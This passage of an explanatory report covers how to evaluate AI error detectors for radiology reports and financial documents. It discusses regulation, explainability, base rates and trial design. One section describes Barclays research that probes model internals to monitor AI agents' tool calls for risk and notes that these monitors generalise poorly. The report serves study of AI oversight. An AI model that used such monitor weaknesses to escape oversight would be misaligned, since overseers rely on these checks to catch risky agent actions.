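SHAP divides a score among the inputs by averaging the effect of adding each one in every possible order. Suppose a text classifier gives a batch record an error score of 0.1 without the phrases "50 mg" and "urgent", 0.7 with only "50 mg", 0.2 with only "urgent" and 0.9 with both. Adding "50 mg" raises the score by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is 0.65. Adding "urgent" raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.8. If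 "urgent" had the larger share, a reviewer would suspect that the classifier was relying on a shortcut.

This still explains the score in terms of inputs and requires no knowledge of how the model computes it, though it could reveal that a detector responds to the wrong thing. The draft also requires evidence that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it report "undecided" instead of giving an answer.

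### Models in US banks

From 2011, US banks checked their models according to a guidance letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance, which the OCC published as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

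The new guidance does not cover generative AI. According to the American Banker, it states that generative and agentic models "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. Other AI models remain in scope, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A classifier that counts words to find errors in a chatbot's answers would be covered if the bank treats it as a model, but the chatbot would not. A detector that writes out its objections is generative, so it is not covered. Whether a probe is covered is again uncertain, since its output is a number but its input comes from a generative model.

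CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. For now, banks largely have to decide for themselves how to check these models, and many will probably start from what they already do. Under SR 11-7, a bank validated a model by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, monitoring it in use, and assessing its "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design and assumptions made sense.

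Interpretability could help a bank most with conceptual soundness. A validator might ask why a direction in a language model's hidden states should indicate a wrong figure in a financial report, rather than just a long sentence or an unfamiliar company. The validator can't answer that from a good AUROC, but controls for length and tests that change the hidden state would help.

Customers who are refused credit have a separate right to reasons. Under Regulation B, a US rule on fair lending, these reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. If a detector's flag leads to a refusal, the lender will need to give a reason such as an income it could not verify, since a high probe score would not be enough.

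### Should regulators demand explanations?

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that regulators should not demand explanations of individual medical decisions. A heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray led a model to diagnose pneumonia, but not which features of that part mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume they were the features a doctor would have used. An explanation can also be wrong, adding a second error instead of revealing the model's. The paper recommends thorough testing in the places where a system will be used, and treats explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

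Medicine has long accepted treatments without fully understanding how they work. The evidence that a treatment works can be much stronger than the theory of why it does. For example, London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that the effect of lithium on mood is still poorly understood.

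Amann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that leaving out explanations threatens core values of medical ethics. A doctor who disagrees with a system needs some basis for deciding which of them is right, and a patient cannot give informed consent to a recommendation that nobody can explain.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) also illustrates a practical argument for interpretable models. In an earlier project, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One model that people could read had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals gave patients with asthma intensive care, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent high-risk patients home. The researchers chose a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.77 over the most accurate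 model, a neural network with an AUROC of 0.86, because they could not tell what else the network had learned. Testing on more data from similar hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the pattern held there too.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Researchers found the asthma rule by inspecting a whole model before anyone used it, which is the kind of audit that Ghassemi and colleagues support. The draft Annex 22 also places its review of features in the testing stage. There is a strong case for requiring this kind of inspection for error detectors, because their scores often depend on length, task or writer.

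Explanations of single outputs are worth requiring when the user can check them. If a detector flags "50 mg" and points to "5 mg" in the prescription, a doctor can compare the two in seconds. The comparison is useful even if the detector flagged the dose for a different reason. A doctor can't check a description of the detector's hidden state this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions often contain false details, which a busy doctor could not recognise.

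Even perfect explanations cover only the errors that a detector flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 discharge summaries contain a wrong dose and the detector catches 40. Doctors can review the reasons for those 40 flags, but they get no warning about the other 10 summaries. The FDA includes among the dangers of automation bias cases where a professional fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A hospital can learn how often the detector misses errors only by testing it on summaries whose errors are already known.

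## What evidence would a detector need before use in medicine or finance?

Researchers have tested error detectors on radiology reports and financial documents, sometimes with very high scores. But most of these tests used artificial errors, and few of the researchers examined how their detectors worked internally.

### Detectors for radiology reports

Some errors in a radiology report can't be detected without the scan. For example, a report may read well even if it doesn't mention fluid around a lung that the chest X-ray shows. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a checker for such cases. An existing image classifier first scores each X-ray for nine findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart. A small language model, fine-tuned on 1,816 examples, then reads the report and the nine scores and flags any disagreement between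 them.

For each group of test items, the researchers took two real reports, one that affirms a finding and one that doesn't. They paired each report once with a high score for that finding and once with a low score, both taken from other patients' X-rays. Two of the four pairs agree and two conflict, so a checker that ignores either the report or the scores can get only half of them right. In an earlier version of the test, which used errors inserted into the text, a model that saw only the report scored well.

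RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the 524 pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that looks for keywords and nearby negations. On a second set, which included reports that two automatic tools had labelled differently, RAD-LINTER classified 93.4% correctly and the keyword program 75.3%.

The test used real reports but artificial mismatches, so these figures do not show that RAD-LINTER finds 98.5% of the errors in real reports. A program decided which pairs conflicted, and no clinician checked its decisions. A flag counted as correct whenever the report disagreed with the score, even if the score was wrong. For the finding in question, the test also left out scores between 0.2 and 0.6, which probably include many of the hard cases. Cheng and colleagues did not examine the model's internals.

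*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) used 30,633 reports on cancer patients from hospitals in Oxford. Each report has a section of detailed findings and a short conclusion. The researchers planted errors in the conclusions, for example by changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe", or by substituting another patient's conclusion. A model with 15 million parameters, trained from scratch on the hospitals' own reports, caught 94.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the original reports. The best general model working from instructions alone, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 84.6% and wrongly flagged 14.2%. Fine-tuning Llama on the task closed the gap, so the difference seems to come from training rather than model size.

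Only seven reports in the test data had real errors that a clinician had later documented. The best of the small models caught the four that confused left and right, but missed two typing errors and a missing negation. Warr and colleagues' only interpretability analysis listed the words that one model attended to most, which doesn't show how the model used them.

The one study based entirely on real errors had much weaker results. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a system that used OpenAI's o3 model to check 1,000 reports for contradictions, such as a blood vessel described as on the right in one section and on the left in another.

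| Version | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| A smaller model first removes headers and other clutter | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| As above, and o3 rechecks each alarm | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

Physicians and radiologists reviewed every flagged report, but nobody reviewed the unflagged ones, so the study doesn't show how many errors the system missed. The reviewers also counted typing errors and anything they couldn't confirm from the scan as false alarms, so the true percentages may be somewhat higher. Kim and colleagues had no access to o3's internals.

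### Detectors for financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a finance benchmark built from 973 mostly Chinese documents published in 2025. GPT-4o inserted 4,123 errors, and five experts checked them. Some errors, such as the date "April 31", take only general knowledge to spot, while others involve misused financial terms. Spotting reasoning errors requires comparing different parts of a document, as when the text reports growth of 10.9% and a table gives 5.7%. A detector gets credit only if it quotes the sentence containing the error and correctly names the type of error.

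| Type of error | GPT-4o, precision | GPT-4o, recall | People, precision | People, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Financial knowledge | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Financial reasoning | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the models, at 0.48 overall and 0.38 for reasoning errors. People scored 0.64 overall. He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025, so current models would probably do much better. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it had written the errors.

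GPT-4o found more errors of every type than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. F1 doesn't show this important difference. An analyst working with the model might find more errors than either could alone, if the analyst could reject the false flags quickly.

Fine-tuning raised the F1 of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.43 to 0.54. The same automated process produced the training and test errors, so some of the gain may not carry over to human mistakes. Results also depended heavily on the kind of document, with a best F1 of about 0.6 on short research reports but below 0.1 on much longer bond prospectuses. He and colleagues did not look inside any of the models.

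### Monitoring research at Barclays

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, two analysts at Barclays, have applied interpretability to finance but have not measured how well their methods find errors in documents. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which gives their own views rather than the bank's, they ran a sparse autoencoder on a small Gemma model and selected two features that fire on financial language. If these features account for less than 20% of all feature activity in an answer, the system retrieves supporting text from company filings and other financial documents. They demonstrated this on one question about a US filing deadline and chose the 20% threshold only for illustration.

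The two features probably track an answer's topic more than its truth. A wrong deadline stated in fluent financial language could activate them strongly, and the system would then not look anything up.

A second paper with the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), is about AI agents that call external tools, for example to fetch market data or place a trade. Tatsat and Shater trained probes on autoencoder features to predict, just before each step, whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the tool call will be. The probe for whether a tool is needed was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw hidden states did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the features because an auditor can inspect them.

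Several of the strongest features fire on numbers or punctuation, which is a possible weakness because the probe may partly detect that a request contains figures. The risk probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but 89% of the tool calls were low-risk, so a probe that always predicted "low" would score almost as well. The risk probe did recognise 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

The researchers also set the top ten features to zero, which reversed the first probe's classification in four of ten cases for GPT-OSS. They point out that this shows what the probe relies on, not what the agent uses to decide. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a "research setup", so the bank is probably not using the method routinely.

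### Why most alarms can be false

Warr and colleagues' detector caught nearly every planted error with few false alarms, but most of the alarms in Kim and colleagues' study were false. Much of the difference arises because errors are rare in ordinary reports.

Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 reports, of which 2% contain an error. The detector flags 90% of the reports with errors (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

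| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No error | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and error rate $\pi$,

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Alarms that are right |
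|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 29% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 65% |
| Error rate falls to 0.5% | 8% |
| Error rate rises to 50%, as in a balanced test set | 95% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few errors. Errors made up 74% of Warr and colleagues' test set, so about 98% of their small model's alarms were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 25% of its alarms would be right in a hospital where 2% of reports have errors.

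A low share of correct alarms can still be acceptable if checking an alarm is quick and the errors are serious. Kim and colleagues assumed that a human review costs $3 per flagged report. On that assumption, their first version costs about $49 for each error found and their third about $19.

### Testing on real errors

Apart from whatever the law requires, a hospital or bank should ask for evidence in stages, starting with tests on stored documents, which can't harm anyone, and ending with routine use. This proposed sequence is an inference from the gaps in these studies, not an official protocol. Cheng and colleagues suggest part of it for RAD-LINTER. They would next test RAD-LINTER on X-rays paired with their own reports, have radiologists judge the flags, and later measure whether the flags help clinicians correct errors.

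The first requirement is a set of naturally occurring errors that experts have labelled without seeing the detector's output. Collecting this set is expensive. If 2% of reports contain an error, experts have to read about 10,000 reports to find 200 errors. With 200 errors, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

Reviewers could save time by checking all the flagged reports but only a random sample of the others. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 unflagged reports would contain about two errors on average. By chance it could easily contain none, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%, or four, which would give 83%. Hospitals could also collect reports that somebody later corrected, like the seven in Warr and colleagues' data, but these include only the errors that people noticed.

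Developers should then report results by type and severity of error, because a detector with a sensitivity of 90% might catch 180 wrong dates and miss 20 wrong doses. In Warr and colleagues' tiny sample of real errors, both models overlooked a missing negation, which could reverse the meaning of a report. In finance, a wrong debt figure should count for more than a typing error in an address. Experts should grade severity before they see the detector's results, so that nobody can reclassify a serious miss as minor.

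A detector next needs testing at a new site, because it may rely on local phrases that radiologists elsewhere don't use. Warr and colleagues kept each patient's reports together when they divided their data, but the training and test reports came from the same hospitals and the same 23 radiologists. Kim and colleagues tried the best version of their detector on two other collections of reports, where 13.3% and 10.5% of its alarms were right, though each figure rests on only two true errors. A bank might similarly test a detector on another country's filings or a longer kind of document.

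If a developer adjusts the alarm threshold for the new site, the final test should use reports that were not used for the adjustment. Tatsat and Shater's agent monitor illustrates why such a test is needed. On an unfamiliar benchmark, without retraining, its risk probes agreed with the expected labels in fewer than half of the cases. In one trading example, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five actions as high-risk, including looking up account information.

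### From a silent trial to routine use

In a silent trial, the detector runs on new reports as they arrive, but the staff who write and use them don't see its alarms. None of the four document studies ran one. A silent trial would measure the actual error rate and the number of alarms per day, and reveal practical problems such as missing data. With the numbers in the earlier example, a hospital that produces 500 reports a day would get about 34 alarms a day, nine of them correct.

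The trial would also show how many of the flagged errors staff correct on their own before anyone acts on the report. If they correct most of them, the detector adds little. The hospital should decide in advance how quickly someone outside the treating team will review the alarms and what that person should do about a dangerous error.

After that, the hospital needs to test how radiologists respond to the alarms. Suppose they correct the report after 80% of the 180 true alarms and wrongly change a correct report after 5% of the 490 false ones. They remove 144 errors and introduce about 25. If they would have found 60 of the 144 without help, the detector reduces the total by about 59 errors, roughly a third of the 180 it flagged.

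These percentages are invented, and only a trial can provide real ones. Researchers could randomly assign radiologists to work with or without the alarms, then count the serious errors left in the final reports. They should include unflagged reports in the count, because radiologists may read those less carefully once they trust the detector. They should also track time, since staff who get 25 false alarms a day may start to dismiss the true ones. A bank could run the same kind of trial with analysts. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on how well the analysts reject false flags.

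A successful trial is evidence only for the version of the detector that the hospital tested. When Kim and colleagues replaced o3 with o4-mini, a cheaper model from the same company, the system found 12 errors instead of 14, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 15.9% to 8.1%, and false alarms rose from 74 to about 136. Before accepting an update, a hospital should test the new version on a fixed set of reports with known errors and compare it with the old version on current reports.

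Routine monitoring should include a random sample of unflagged reports. If the hospital reviews only flagged reports, a detector that has stopped flagging one kind of error may appear to be improving. The detector should also be retested whenever the system that writes the reports changes, because the changed system may make errors that are new to the detector.

### What mechanistic evidence could add

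A hospital could complete this sequence without knowing how the detector works. But mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about the computation behind the detector's verdicts, could help the hospital decide what else to test, since no test set covers every kind of error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that small models check sums mostly by comparing written numbers. A financial detector that works this way would probably notice when the text gives growth of 10.9% and a table gives 5.7%. If both give 10.9% but the revenue figures imply 5.7%, it would probably miss the error. A benchmark made up only of contradictions between stated figures would not reveal this weakness.

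Looking inside a detector may also expose shortcuts. The Barclays monitor has number and punctuation features, so an obvious test is to give the agent requests that contain many figures but don't require a tool. But researchers can often find shortcuts without looking inside. Cheng and colleagues discovered the flaw in their earlier test by hiding one of the inputs. Warr and colleagues retrained models without errors involving particular pairs of severity words, such as "mild" and "severe", then tested them on those errors. Recall fell by 1.5 to 26 percentage points. It would probably have fallen much further if the models had merely memorised suspicious words.

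A third use is to detect when an update to the language model has made a probe unreliable. Tatsat and Shater warn that autoencoder features may also not stay the same from one version of a model to the next. A developer could run the same 1,000 reports through the old and new models and compare the probe's scores. If the two sets of scores rank the reports very differently, the probe probably needs refitting. This check requires no new labels, so it can reveal a problem before anyone has counted missed errors. But similar scores don't prove that the probe still works on new reports, and a hospital can't run the check on a commercial model whose hidden states it can't access.

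Internal evidence may also be useful after an accident. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on identifying which parts of the context drove a model's decisions. If a detector misses a tenfold overdose, a similar investigation might show that an unusual abbreviation was responsible, and the hospital could then search for other reports that contain it.

Understanding the mechanism cannot replace the other evidence, though. Even with a complete account of a circuit, a hospital would not know how often its doctors write the kind of error the circuit misses, or how they respond to an alarm.

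### Testing a mechanistic claim in advance

A developer could test an explanation of a detector's failures by using it to predict which cases the detector will miss, and then checking. This is stricter than finding an explanation that fits known failures, which is easy. The test has four steps.

1. Write down the claim about the mechanism, the errors it implies the detector will miss, and similar errors it implies the detector will catch.
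2. Have someone else collect or create new examples of both, matched for length, subject and the size of the error.
3. Ask a person who knows the detector's past results but nothing about its internals to predict the outcome for the same examples.
4. Run the detector and compare both sets of predictions with the results.

Suppose the claim is that a financial detector compares growth figures with each other but doesn't recalculate them from revenue. The results might look like this.

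| Error | Prediction | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong growth figure in the text, correct figure in the table | Caught | 94 of 100 caught |
| Same wrong growth figure in both places | Missed | 91 of 100 missed |

The claim predicts 185 of the 200 results correctly, or 92.5%. If the person without access to the internals gets only 55% right, the mechanistic work has revealed something new about the detector. If that person gets 90% right, the claim may still be true but adds little to what ordinary testing had already shown. If the detector catches 60 of the 100 repeated errors, the claim is wrong or incomplete, because the detector must have another way to find them.

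The prediction should also be specific, because "the detector will miss some subtle errors" would be true of almost any detector. If the prediction holds, researchers can strengthen the evidence by changing the component they believe is responsible and checking whether the predicted misses disappear while other verdicts stay the same.

None of the four document studies ran a test like this. Bertolazzi and colleagues came close when they tested repeated errors. Most of their models usually missed these errors, as the mechanism implies, but Phi-3-Mini caught so many that comparing written numbers cannot be the whole explanation.

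Even when tests confirm a prediction that a detector will miss a certain kind of error, its importance depends on how common those errors are in practice. If 40 of a bank's 200 known errors repeat the same wrong figure and the detector misses all of them, its sensitivity cannot exceed 80%, even if it catches all the others. The bank could then add a simple program that recalculates growth from the revenue figures. If only two of the 200 errors are of this kind, the bank would probably do better to spend its time reducing false alarms.
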